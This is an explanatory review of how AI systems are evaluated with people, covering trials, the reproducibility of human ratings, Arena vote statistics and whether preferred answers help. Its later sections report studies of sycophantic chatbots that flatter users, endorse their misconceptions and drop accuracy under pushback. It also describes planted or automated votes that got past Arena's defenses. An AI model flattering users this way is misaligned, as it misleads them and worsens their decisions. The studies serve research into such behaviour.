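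Control participants can also benefit from AI without using it, when a classmate passes on a chatbot's suggestions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of random assignment to the way people might influence each other. In a school this usually means assigning whole classes, as Bastani and colleagues did. But students in a class resemble one another, so this gives less precise estimates than assigning the same number of students individually.

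Working without AI is also getting harder to define. METR's first trial banned generative AI in the control condition but allowed search engines, some of which use AI internally. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so a study of an assistant always measures its advantage over some earlier tool.

A study can reasonably compare a new assistant with no AI at all, or with whatever people use today. In the second case, AI use in the control group isn't cheating, and the researchers shouldn't correct for it. But the baseline changes every year. If each new assistant is only slightly better than the tools people already have, each study would report a small benefit even as the total effect of AI became very large, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem.

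### When the model changes

An AI company can change a model, its safety filters or its hidden instructions during a study without telling anyone, whereas the drug in a drug trial usually stays the same. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was designing a cybersecurity experiment when the model they had planned to use began refusing more requests. Its name hadn't changed, but the researcher could no longer get the earlier version.

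How much the change distorts the result depends on whether it affects participants evenly. Suppose a chatbot raises people's scores by 0.5 questions before an update and by 1.5 questions after it. If half of each group takes part before the update and half after, the study finds an average benefit of 1 question. The comparison between groups is fair, but that average doesn't match the benefit of either version.

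Suppose most of the AI group takes part in the first month and most of the control group in the third, after news of an update to the AI has attracted keener participants. The difference between the groups then reflects both the AI's effect and the change in who signed up. Recruiting both groups at a steady rate prevents this. The problem grows with the length of a study, so studies long enough to show learning are the most exposed to updates.

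Researchers are usually advised to "pin" the model, which means using a fixed version for the whole study and reporting its exact name and settings. That requires the company's cooperation, and some companies don't offer fixed versions of everything around the model, such as search tools and filters. A pinned model can also become outdated before the study ends. Four new frontier models came out during one biology trial (METR, 2026). Such a trial can take many weeks, but companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it.

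Reviewers may ask why a study didn't test the latest model, but participants in a second study with that model wouldn't be comparable to the original ones. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that people tested six months later are more familiar with LLMs, which changes how they perform. If the second study finds a bigger benefit, the improvement may come from the model, the users or both.

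Researchers can partly separate the effect of newer models from the effect of changes in users by keeping an older model in a new study. If the study randomly assigns people to the old model or its successor, both groups have the same familiarity with AI, so the difference between them comes from the models. Comparing the old model's results in the earlier and new studies then roughly shows how much the users have changed. METR's pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 could serve as the earlier study. A later study could assign new participants to Fable 5 or a newer model, using the same script, if Anthropic still offers Fable 5.

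## Do human ratings of AI answers come out the same twice?

Many claims about AI systems rest on preference evaluations or ratings of single answers. Both ought to be easy to repeat, because researchers can save the answers and have new raters judge the same text years later, even if the company has retired the model. If the new ratings differ from the old ones, researchers can't even establish which answers people prefer.

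### Laboratories that reran published ratings

In the ReproHum project, laboratories in several countries rerun published human evaluations of computer-written text. They report their results through ReproNLP, a yearly exercise in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software. The systems evaluated are mostly older programs that summarize, paraphrase or simplify text, but rating their output is much like rating a chatbot's. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest round and compares it with those since 2023. It calls the reruns "reproductions", but they are replications because they use new raters.

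The main measure is CV*, a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. It expresses the spread between an original score and its repeats as a percentage of their average, so a lower CV* means closer agreement. For example, five people rated the readability of a program's questions and answers about children's stories on a scale from 1 to 5. The program scored 4.71, then 3.85 when five new people repeated the ratings.

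The calculation starts by subtracting 1 from each score, so that the scale begins at zero. That gives 3.71 and 2.85, with an average of 3.28. The sample standard deviation of two numbers is their difference divided by √2, here 0.608. A standard deviation from only two numbers tends to be too low, so the method divides it by 0.798. It then divides by the average and multiplies by 1.125, another small-sample correction:

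CV* = 1.125 × (0.608 / 0.798) / 3.28 ≈ 0.261, or 26.1%

With two scores, these steps nearly cancel out, and CV* is almost exactly the gap divided by the average (0.86 / 3.28, or 26.2%).

Belz and colleagues call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. These bands are relative to the values that reruns in this field have produced so far. By that standard the readability study did only moderately well. The new raters gave lower scores to all three sources of questions, including the human-written ones, but ranked them in the same order. A developer would have chosen the same system from either set of ratings, but a readability score of 4.7 out of 5 in the original study fell to 3.9 in the rerun.

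### One evaluation that held up and one that didn't

The closest match between runs came from repeating a 2021 study by Bai and colleagues, which tested systems that summarize a text in another language. Seven people saw four summaries at a time and marked the most and least informative. A system's score was the share of times it was marked best minus the share of times it was marked worst. In the rerun, no score moved by more than 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average CV* was 1.08, and all six pairs of systems kept their order.

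Agreement was far worse in a 2022 study by August and colleagues. Two people checked computer-written definitions of scientific terms for factual errors, using the internet if they wished. The table shows how often both found an error.

| Method of writing definitions | Original study | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% |

In the original study, one of the three methods clearly did best. In the rerun, the three methods performed about the same, and the one that had done best made the most errors. Only one of the three pairs of methods ranked in the same order both times, and the average CV* (the coefficient of variation, corrected for small samples) was 58.7.

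Belz and colleagues also gave the task to LLMs, which found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the definitions, the same order as in the original study. They infer that the original study is probably closer to the truth and that the two new raters may have been unusual. That seems plausible, though the LLMs could have overlooked the same errors as the original raters. With only two raters, replacing one can change every score.

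CV* depends on how a study reports its judgments. If August and colleagues had reported the percentage of definitions without errors rather than with them, SVM's scores would have been 84% and 43%. Its CV* would have fallen from 112 to 64, and the study's average CV* from 58.7 to about 43. CV* is also hard to interpret when scores are close to zero, because a small gap is then a large percentage of the average.

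The measure also makes best-and-worst scores look more reproducible than they are. Every comparison produces one best and one worst, so the systems' scores always add up to about zero, and a strict group of raters can't lower them all. After the shift to a scale from 0 to 2, their average is always about 1. A change of 0.1 in a system's score would give a CV* of about 10, which counts as good, yet only 0.05 separated the two weakest systems in the study by Bai and colleagues. The unchanged ranking is therefore better evidence of that study's success than its CV* of 1.

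Some evaluations have had two reruns. In a 2021 study by Hosking and Lapata, people chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original sentence. Two laboratories repeated it with 120 raters each, and both found the same order as the original study for all six pairs of systems. Another study used four raters to compare two summarizing programs. One laboratory that repeated it confirmed the winner, but the other found a slight preference for the loser. With only one of these reruns, readers could have concluded either that the result replicates or that it doesn't.

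### What the more repeatable evaluations had in common

The rounds from 2023 to 2025 cover 26 sets of ratings. By the bands above, eight had good reproducibility, 13 medium and five poor. Ratings from larger groups were generally more reproducible. Fourteen evaluations used at least seven people, and all but one of them had a CV* below 23.

Evaluations that offered simple choices were also fairly reproducible. Most of the evaluations with a CV* under 11 gave raters no more than three possible answers. The two worst results, 85 and 150, came from tasks in which people counted things, such as the facts in a text that the data contradicted. This may be partly because the counts were low. If one group finds 0.2 contradicted facts per text and another finds 0.5, the CV* is about 85. Counts of supported facts from the same study, which were presumably higher, had a CV* of only 12.

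Relative judgments, in which raters compare systems, averaged a CV* of 16.4, against 23.1 for direct ratings of one output at a time. Three evaluations measured whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning. The two that used comparisons reproduced very well, with CV* values of 4 and 6, while the one that used a slider from 0 to 100 had a CV* of about 30.

These patterns are only suggestive, because no study varied one feature at a time. The slider study, for instance, also had six raters, far fewer than the other two. Three of the good results came from a study with only three raters, so a large group isn't always necessary. Comparisons have a built-in advantage because raters' strictness doesn't affect them, but they can't show whether any of the answers is good enough to use.

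### Evaluations that nobody could repeat

The ReproHum team had planned to choose from a much larger set of studies. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, searched two leading NLP venues for papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned human evaluation and participants. They found 177 and kept 116, dropping those that had no suitable evaluation, needed doctors, or would have cost more than about $2,000 to repeat.

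Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers contained enough public information to repeat their experiments, and about half didn't report how many people had taken part. The team emailed each paper's authors, and 39% replied. Many of those no longer had the files, often because a graduate student had left. The team ended up with everything it needed to repeat experiments from 15 papers, or 13%.

The team then picked six experiments and began to set them up. Five had errors or design flaws that made the team doubt they were worth repeating. It gave up its original plan and decided to standardize and correct each experiment, then have two laboratories run the corrected version.

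The reruns cover studies whose authors answered emails and had kept their materials. Those authors were probably more careful than average, so typical NLP evaluations from that period may well be less repeatable than the 26 suggest.

### Do raters agree with one another?

When a new group of raters gives different scores, one likely reason is that people disagree about what a good answer is. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) collected judgments of about 30,000 possible replies in conversations. Five people compared each reply with one by a professional writer, judging whether the content and style were similar and whether the reply was reasonable. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items.

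Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky agreement, averaged 0.33:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each choose A half the time and B half the time. They would agree on 50% of items by chance, so a kappa of 0.33 means they agree on about 67%.

Unanimity among five people is a demanding test. If each rater independently gave the more common of two answers 76% of the time, all five would agree on only a quarter of the items, but the majority would still give that answer about 91% of the time. Low agreement is compatible with stable averages, provided enough people rate each item. But some real items are easy and others are close to a coin toss, and adding raters can't produce a clear verdict on an item that divides people.

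Careful raters disagree too. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, recruited four motivated computer science students and gave them clear guidelines and unlimited time. The students judged answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on qualities like organization and reasoning. Of the 20 agreement scores, calculated with a version of kappa for more than two raters, the highest was about 0.27 and five were below zero, meaning the students agreed less than they would by chance. So a platform that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would lose some conscientious raters.

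Many disagreements between raters are mild. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could declare a tie. Two raters gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time, but they picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. Often one rater saw a small difference where the other saw none.

Agreement can also be very high. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of nine raters had an average correlation of 0.967 across 300 AI answers. High correlations are easier to get when some answers are plainly bad and others plainly good, so agreement on one set of answers is a poor guide to agreement on another, especially if raters are comparing two strong models in the second.

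### Do people agree with themselves?

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), Prolific participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

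If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 79%. It should be wider because only ten people made the comparisons. People who had called one answer "much better" repeated their choice 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". We would expect a difference in this direction, but it could be chance. The 32% of choices that changed weren't all reversals, since participants could switch to "about the same".

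In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were, then saw some pairs again later in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, of form in 18, and of meaning in 19. The samples are tiny, but both studies suggest that a noticeable share of single judgments would change on another day.

Random changes of mind make a real preference look weaker, though they don't favor either system. Suppose people must choose A or B, and each person gives their usual answer 80% of the time. They would give the same answer twice 68% of the time, as in the ChatGPT study. If 60% of people usually prefer A, A would get only 56% of the votes (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). Detecting that smaller lead takes about 2.8 times as many votes.

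### Raters become harder to please

People's standards can also shift steadily in one direction. The best evidence comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can write a prompt and read answers from two models. Visitors vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad" before learning the models' names.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only models that hadn't changed, such as dated versions that companies promise not to change. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the share averaged 17.1% over the period. It rose in all 14 pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, on average from 15.5% to 23.3%.

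A change in who votes can't fully explain this, because the same voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. The site's data identify voters by internet address, though, so some "voters" may be several people who share a connection. Harder questions could also explain the rise. It persisted when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts, but the data don't include the prompts themselves, so the adjustment may be incomplete.

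Choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, even as the share of votes rejecting both answers kept rising. This fits the ReproNLP finding that comparisons are more repeatable than direct ratings.

A company that compares this year's ratings of a new assistant with last year's ratings of the old one would therefore underestimate its progress. It can avoid this by having this year's raters judge saved answers from the old assistant, much as researchers can keep an older model in a new trial. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction, using other pairs of unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters had become. Adjusting for this cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

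### How many votes does a comparison need?

Suppose 52% of voters would prefer model A to model B. If a site collects n votes that pick a winner, the standard error of A's share is about 0.5/√n. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true lead over 50% has to be 2.8 standard errors, as in a with-and-without trial. Writing that lead as δ:

δ = 2.8 × 0.5 / √n, so n = 1.96 / δ²

With δ = 0.02, this comes to 4,900 votes. Telling 55% from 50% takes only 784.

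Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses the same formula but asks for 90% power, which raises the 1.96 to 2.63.

| True share preferring A | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 784 | about 1,050 |
| 52% | 4,900 | about 6,600 |
| 51% | 19,600 | about 26,300 |

Ties and "both are bad" votes don't count towards these totals. If they make up a third of all votes, a site needs about 7,350 votes to get 4,900 that pick a winner.

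Most of the margins in Lee's data are wide, although the paper's abstract describes most comparisons as having small margins. Lee examined 34 pairs of Arena models, each with at least 200 votes that picked a winner. In the median pair, the better model won about 82% of the time, and 26 votes would be enough to detect that. Only six pairs were within 10 points of an even split. Their median lead was about 7 points, which takes roughly 500 votes to detect. But buyers often have to choose between leading models that are hard to tell apart, and those comparisons need thousands of votes.

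Lee also found that the balance of preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 questions, than on Arena, where visitors ask whatever they like. A fixed set can therefore take fewer votes to tell two models apart, but the result applies to a narrower range of questions.

Lee recommends planning a study from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In one example, A wins 56% of 50 votes, which leads to a target of 731 votes. But the 95% interval around that 56% runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true figure were 70%, 66 votes would be enough, and if it were 52%, the study would need nine times its target. A pilot of that size can't measure a small difference, though it can reveal a large one. Planning for the smallest lead that would matter is safer, as it is in a trial.

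With 500 votes, a study would detect a true 52% preference only about 15% of the time, so Lee warns against treating an inconclusive result as a tie.

Lee's figures also assume that votes are independent. A check for related votes made almost no difference, but it grouped votes by prompt, and Arena's visitors rarely use the same prompt twice. The check therefore couldn't show whether votes by the same person resemble one another. If they do, more votes would be needed.

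Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilized, after at least 1,000 votes and usually more, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). If all 1,000 votes picked a winner against a single rival, the site could reliably detect a win rate about 4.4 points above 50%. In practice, the votes are spread over many opponents, and indirect comparisons need more votes. If model A wins 52% of its votes and model B wins 50% against the same opponents, each needs about 9,800 votes to show the difference, four times as many in total as a direct contest would need.

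### Can two votes change the top model?

To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score θ. The predicted chance that model i beats model j depends on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

This lets the site compare models it has rarely paired directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. Multiplying them gives odds of 2.25 to 1 for A against C, or about a 69% chance that A wins.

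Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (ICLR 2026), asked how few votes they could remove and still change a ranking. They estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

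The two votes were upsets in which the second-place model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote's pull on a score is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted chance of winning. Losing a match that a model had a 95% chance of winning therefore pulls its score down nearly twice as hard as losing an even match. Such votes may be mistakes. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) that some voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention.

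The researchers picked these two votes for their influence, and losing two at random would hardly ever have the same effect. Near-ties are also easy to reverse. Suppose A beats B by 5,010 votes to 4,990. Removing 21 of A's votes, or 0.2% of the total, reverses the result, but the original lead was too small to trust. A lead has to reach about 196 votes in 10,000 to be statistically significant, and reversing that would mean removing about 2% of all votes. A ranking that depends on 0.003% of the votes is effectively a tie.

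Huang and colleagues partly accept this, reporting that models with closer scores are easier to swap in rank. They found professional basketball rankings similarly fragile, as dropping 17 of 109,892 games changes the top team. MT-Bench was much sturdier, since changing its top model required dropping 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%). They credit its expert raters and carefully written questions. It also ranked only six models, which leaves more room for large gaps between them.

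Confidence intervals don't entirely solve this problem. Huang and colleagues also found rankings in which a model was the sole leader even after allowing for chance, but lost that position when they dropped a small fraction of the votes. The summary of a conference talk on the work, ICML's *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, explains that people use a ranking to predict how models will do on future tasks. Confidence intervals assume that the tasks in the data are a random sample of those future tasks, but they aren't. If a few unusual prompts decide the winner, a slightly different mix of users could produce a different winner.

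The study gives good reason to ignore the order of closely ranked models, but it doesn't show that two votes could move a weak model above a strong one.

Careless voting has a broader effect, because it can involve thousands of votes. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in an Arena dataset with random ones and tracked three models. One rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed in 21st place. Random votes at this rate shrink real differences only slightly, so a model that wins 60% of its votes would still win 59%. Models probably moved so far because many in the middle of the table had almost the same score. Nobody knows how many real votes are careless, so the 10% is an assumption.

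Dishonest votes do more damage because they all push in one direction. Zhao and colleagues gave 10% of all votes in the dataset to a chosen model. They did this for three models, and each rose by at least four places. On a site with two million votes, that would take 200,000 fake votes, but an attack on the top places may need far fewer. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking. Zhao's team also got 100 automated votes past Arena's defenses in October 2024, marking them all as ties to avoid distorting the results.

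Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Suppose A's interval runs from 1494 to 1506, B's from 1490 to 1500 and C's from 1473 to 1487. A and B could each be first or second, so they count as tied, while C is third. The rule is cautious because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is significant. It would have shown the two versions of GPT-4 as tied if their intervals overlapped, as intervals for such close scores normally do. But the spread accounts only for chance, so it doesn't reveal votes cast to push a particular model up.

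## Do people do better with the answers they prefer?

Even if a vote came out the same every time, it would show only which answer people prefer. To find out whether the preferred answer helps them more, researchers have to record people's opinions and their results in the same study. Studies that do this mostly find that votes and satisfaction scores only weakly predict benefit, and are sometimes higher for the answer that helps less.

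### Opinions and results from the same people

The most direct test comes from Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 mathematics and trivia questions. The 126 participants, from university courses and online forums, picked the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. They then used a calculator or a web search to follow one of the two plans, chosen at random.

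To decide which plan helped more, the team used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard a task is while allowing for the skill of the people attempting it. A plan counted as more helpful if it made the question easier to answer correctly and quickly. The plan that most people preferred was more helpful for 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Across all 300 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 59%.

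These figures probably understate people's judgment a little. Each plan had only about seven users, so the researchers must sometimes have been wrong about which plan was better. If their labels were right 75% of the time, a perfect judge would have scored only 75%, and the observed 54% would mean a true accuracy of about 58%, which is still poor.

Balepur and colleagues found little difference in speed or accuracy between people who happened to get the plan they had picked and people who got the one they had rejected. This is evidence against the possibility that people who disagree about which plan is best each know what suits them.

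Programmers' preferences predicted their performance somewhat better, though the programmers badly misjudged one assistant. In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 people, mostly computer science students, spent 35 minutes on coding tasks. Some had no AI, and the others had one of seven assistants, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The table combines results for both kinds of assistant, except for the figures on accepted suggestions.

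| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Typed-code suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 4.2 |

CodeLlama-34b seems to have saved people nearly as much time as GPT-3.5, yet they liked it least. In the chat version, people were 23% faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b (interval 3% to 39%). They complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored their existing code and that its chat replies took about ten seconds instead of five. The estimates of time saved are imprecise, and only GPT-3.5's was statistically significant. GPT-3.5 also did well on every measure, so people's preferences were of some use. But a company that chose between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance rate would probably have picked CodeLlama-7b,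 which didn't save any time.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap in performance. Each of 24 students debugged two machine learning programs, one with a chatbot that agreed with their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one (P = 0.003). Their helpfulness and reliability ratings did not differ significantly, and 71% said they had noticed no difference between the two chatbots.

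The students did report that their program had improved more with the corrective chatbot (P = 0.04). They apparently noticed the better result without crediting the chatbot for it, so asking about the program was more informative than asking about the chatbot. With only 24 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference in the ratings. The performance gap is probably larger than it would be in everyday use, because the researchers designed one chatbot to endorse mistakes and had students write down their theories before asking for help.

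### Format, length and delivery

In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) compared human and AI comments on short stories containing language that demeans people with disabilities. The comments marked phrases, explained the problem and suggested a rewrite. About 107 people with disabilities, recruited through Prolific, judged both sets, believing that both came from AI. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with each set about 72% of the time. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's comments, 23.4% preferred the human ones, and 32.7% were undecided.

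Format is a likely reason. The AI organized its overall analysis in bullet points, each with a short explanation and an alternative, while the human version used essay-like prose. But the two also differed in tone and content, so the study can't isolate the effect of layout. GPT-4o had also condensed many people's answers into the "human" comments, which the researchers then edited. A clear layout may be a real advantage in a writing tool, but the study didn't measure whether readers of either version went on to write better stories.

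Length is the best-known influence on votes, but much of the evidence comes from AI judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI models ranked answers to medical questions. Answers twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher for single questions and up to 3 places higher for conversations. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute this kind of preference to the amount of information in the answer. The preference is then partly reasonable, since a longer answer may contain something useful. They suggest comparing answers of similar length.

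People's preference for length looks weaker and less consistent. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined human preference data in which the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. This gap doesn't directly measure the effect of length, because the two answers in a pair may have been about equally long. In the experiment with plans, people favored plans with fewer steps, whereas AI judges favored trivia plans with more. Simple features such as length and overlap with the question's wording explained 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences, but at most about 5% of the variation in which plan helped.

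There is less direct evidence about confident wording. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a public voting site run by the French government, lists confidence, emojis and a conversational tone as possible biases but doesn't estimate their effects. In the study by Smith and colleagues, the preferred AI comments were the more cautious ones, with phrases like "may reinforce stereotypes". *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found that upvotes on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit correlated more with emotional and expressive writing than with explicit reasoning. Popular writers may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the writing style caused the upvotes.

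The cleanest evidence that votes depend on more than the words comes from an unintended experiment at compar:IA. From March 2026, when a visitor entered a prompt that a model had answered before, the site randomly chose whether to generate a new answer or replay the stored one. A new answer appeared gradually as the model wrote it, while a stored one appeared almost at once. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) identified 265 texts that visitors had seen in both forms. Among votes that picked a winner, the same text won 57% of the time when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once.

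Voters also called the instant version less complete and more often incorrect, even though the text was identical. So a voter's explanation can be as unreliable as the vote. The site's designers had expected faster answers to have an advantage. Chen and colleagues suggest that gradual text may seem to have taken more effort, or may simply be easier to read, but they can't tell which from their data. A site that stores popular answers to save money, and shows them instantly, could therefore lower a model's ranking without changing the model.

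### Agreement and flattery

People also tend to like being told they are right. AI researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree too readily "sycophancy". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested its effects in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people thought they were in the wrong, then read an AI reply. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

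In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. But it left them 28% less willing to repair the relationship after an imagined dispute, and 10% less willing after a real one. The experiments measured only intentions and did not check whether anyone apologized. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence of harm, because there the flattering reply contradicted what most people thought, while in the real ones the participant may have been in the right.

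In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The question "which is better?" combines these reasons into a single answer, so researchers who care about usefulness should ask about it separately.

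More flattery doesn't always bring higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one AI model: one told to put accuracy first, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter strongly, and one given no special instructions. Simulated users then pushed each version towards wrong answers. The accuracy-first version still answered 82% of questions correctly, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly flattering one 9%.

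Separately, 200 Prolific participants discussed political topics with one of the four versions of the chatbot. They rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction score was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary version. But neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, possibly because the ordinary one already agreed with users most of the time. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how readily it agreed. People may have disliked a cold tone more than the disagreement itself.

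Another 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the four versions. An AI grader's scores for the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, and the interval around each difference from the ordinary version stayed within about 0.2 points of zero on a five-point scale. So the approval gap in the discussions did not appear in the quality of the emails, although the ratings and the emails came from different people. The task, which involved two short emails, may also have been too easy to reveal a difference.

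### Feeling helped

Researchers can ask people how much an AI system helped them instead of asking for a vote. The answers can be very wrong, as when developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up. Expectations seem to be part of the reason. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people did a pointing task with a placebo that the researchers labeled as AI. They expected to do better with it, but their ratings after the task were no different. Most still reported noticing some AI support, and they generally liked it.

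Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, compared the expected and actual benefits of using AI in three preregistered studies with 2,691 people. The tasks were simple, such as adding two numbers or naming Olympic medalists. One group predicted that AI would save 56 seconds per task on average. When the researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, it saved about 7 seconds, a difference that could have been due to chance. On the easier tasks, people took 10 seconds longer with AI because they had to write or paste a prompt and read the reply.

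Experience with AI didn't correct the mistake. People who had done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, while those who had started without it chose it for 27.7%. They were also more convinced that AI was faster. High usage is therefore weak evidence that a tool saves time. But people rated the work as less effortful when they were assigned to use AI, so some of them may have been happy to work more slowly because it felt easier.

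People can also value help that has no measurable effect on their performance. In *FaciliTrain* (2026), a study of training for group discussion leaders, those who received AI feedback showed about the same skill as those who practiced without it. In later interviews, nearly everyone preferred having the feedback, including people in the control group. The researchers suggest that it keeps people motivated. If so, a benefit might appear after months of practice, but the interviews can't establish that.

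Satisfaction ratings also depend on who gives them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had asked to talk to an AI rated its support more highly than people who had wanted a human but got the AI. An AI judge found no difference in empathy between its replies to the two groups. A company that surveys only people who chose to use its chatbot should therefore expect higher scores than it would get from everyone else.

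### Why votes can miss what helps

Raters often can't tell whether an answer is correct. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness has to judge the reply partly by how it reads. Using expert raters partly solves this problem. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (*Preferred, Not Safer*, 2026) analyzed 26,804 choices that at least 736 clinicians made between AI answers to medical questions. The clinicians also scored the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The most preferred model had the highest rate of failing harmlessness scores (18%), and the third most preferred had the lowest (5%).

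The models didn't all answer the same questions, so those rates don't show which model is safest. Comparing the answers within each pair is more informative. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than the safety and accuracy scores they gave. However, completeness can also affect safety, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign could harm a patient.

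Raters can favor the less accurate chatbot even when they check every answer perfectly. Suppose chatbot A gets 80% of questions right, chatbot B gets 70%, and their errors are unrelated. Only A is right on 24% of questions, and only B is right on 14%. On the remaining 62%, both are right or both are wrong, so raters choose by layout and pick B 60% of the time. A then wins 24% + 0.4 × 62%, or about 49% of the votes. If raters couldn't check the answers and always chose by layout, A would win only 40%.

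Raters also usually judge an answer before using it. In one trivia question, Balepur and colleagues asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. Most people preferred a plan to find the answer with a single search, but that search led one user to an irrelevant page. Everyone who followed the other plan, which used two smaller searches, answered correctly. The team also examined 100 failed attempts by people and an AI agent using the least helpful plans. Most of the failures came from carrying out a sound step badly, which checking the plan for errors wouldn't have revealed.

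In the trial by Bean and colleagues, too, the chatbots alone identified medical conditions far better than people using them did. A rater who saw only the chatbots' own answers would have had little reason to expect the people using them to do so much worse.

Finally, raters rarely lose anything by choosing badly. Visitors to voting sites are unpaid, and Zhao and colleagues point out that nothing rewards them for judging carefully. Participants in the experiment with plans could earn a bonus for speed and accuracy, but their vote didn't affect which plan they received. Making people use the answer they chose would give them a reason to think harder, but it wouldn't necessarily make them better judges, since the students with the agreeable chatbot used it for a whole task and still rated it about as helpful as the other one.

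### When a preference is good evidence

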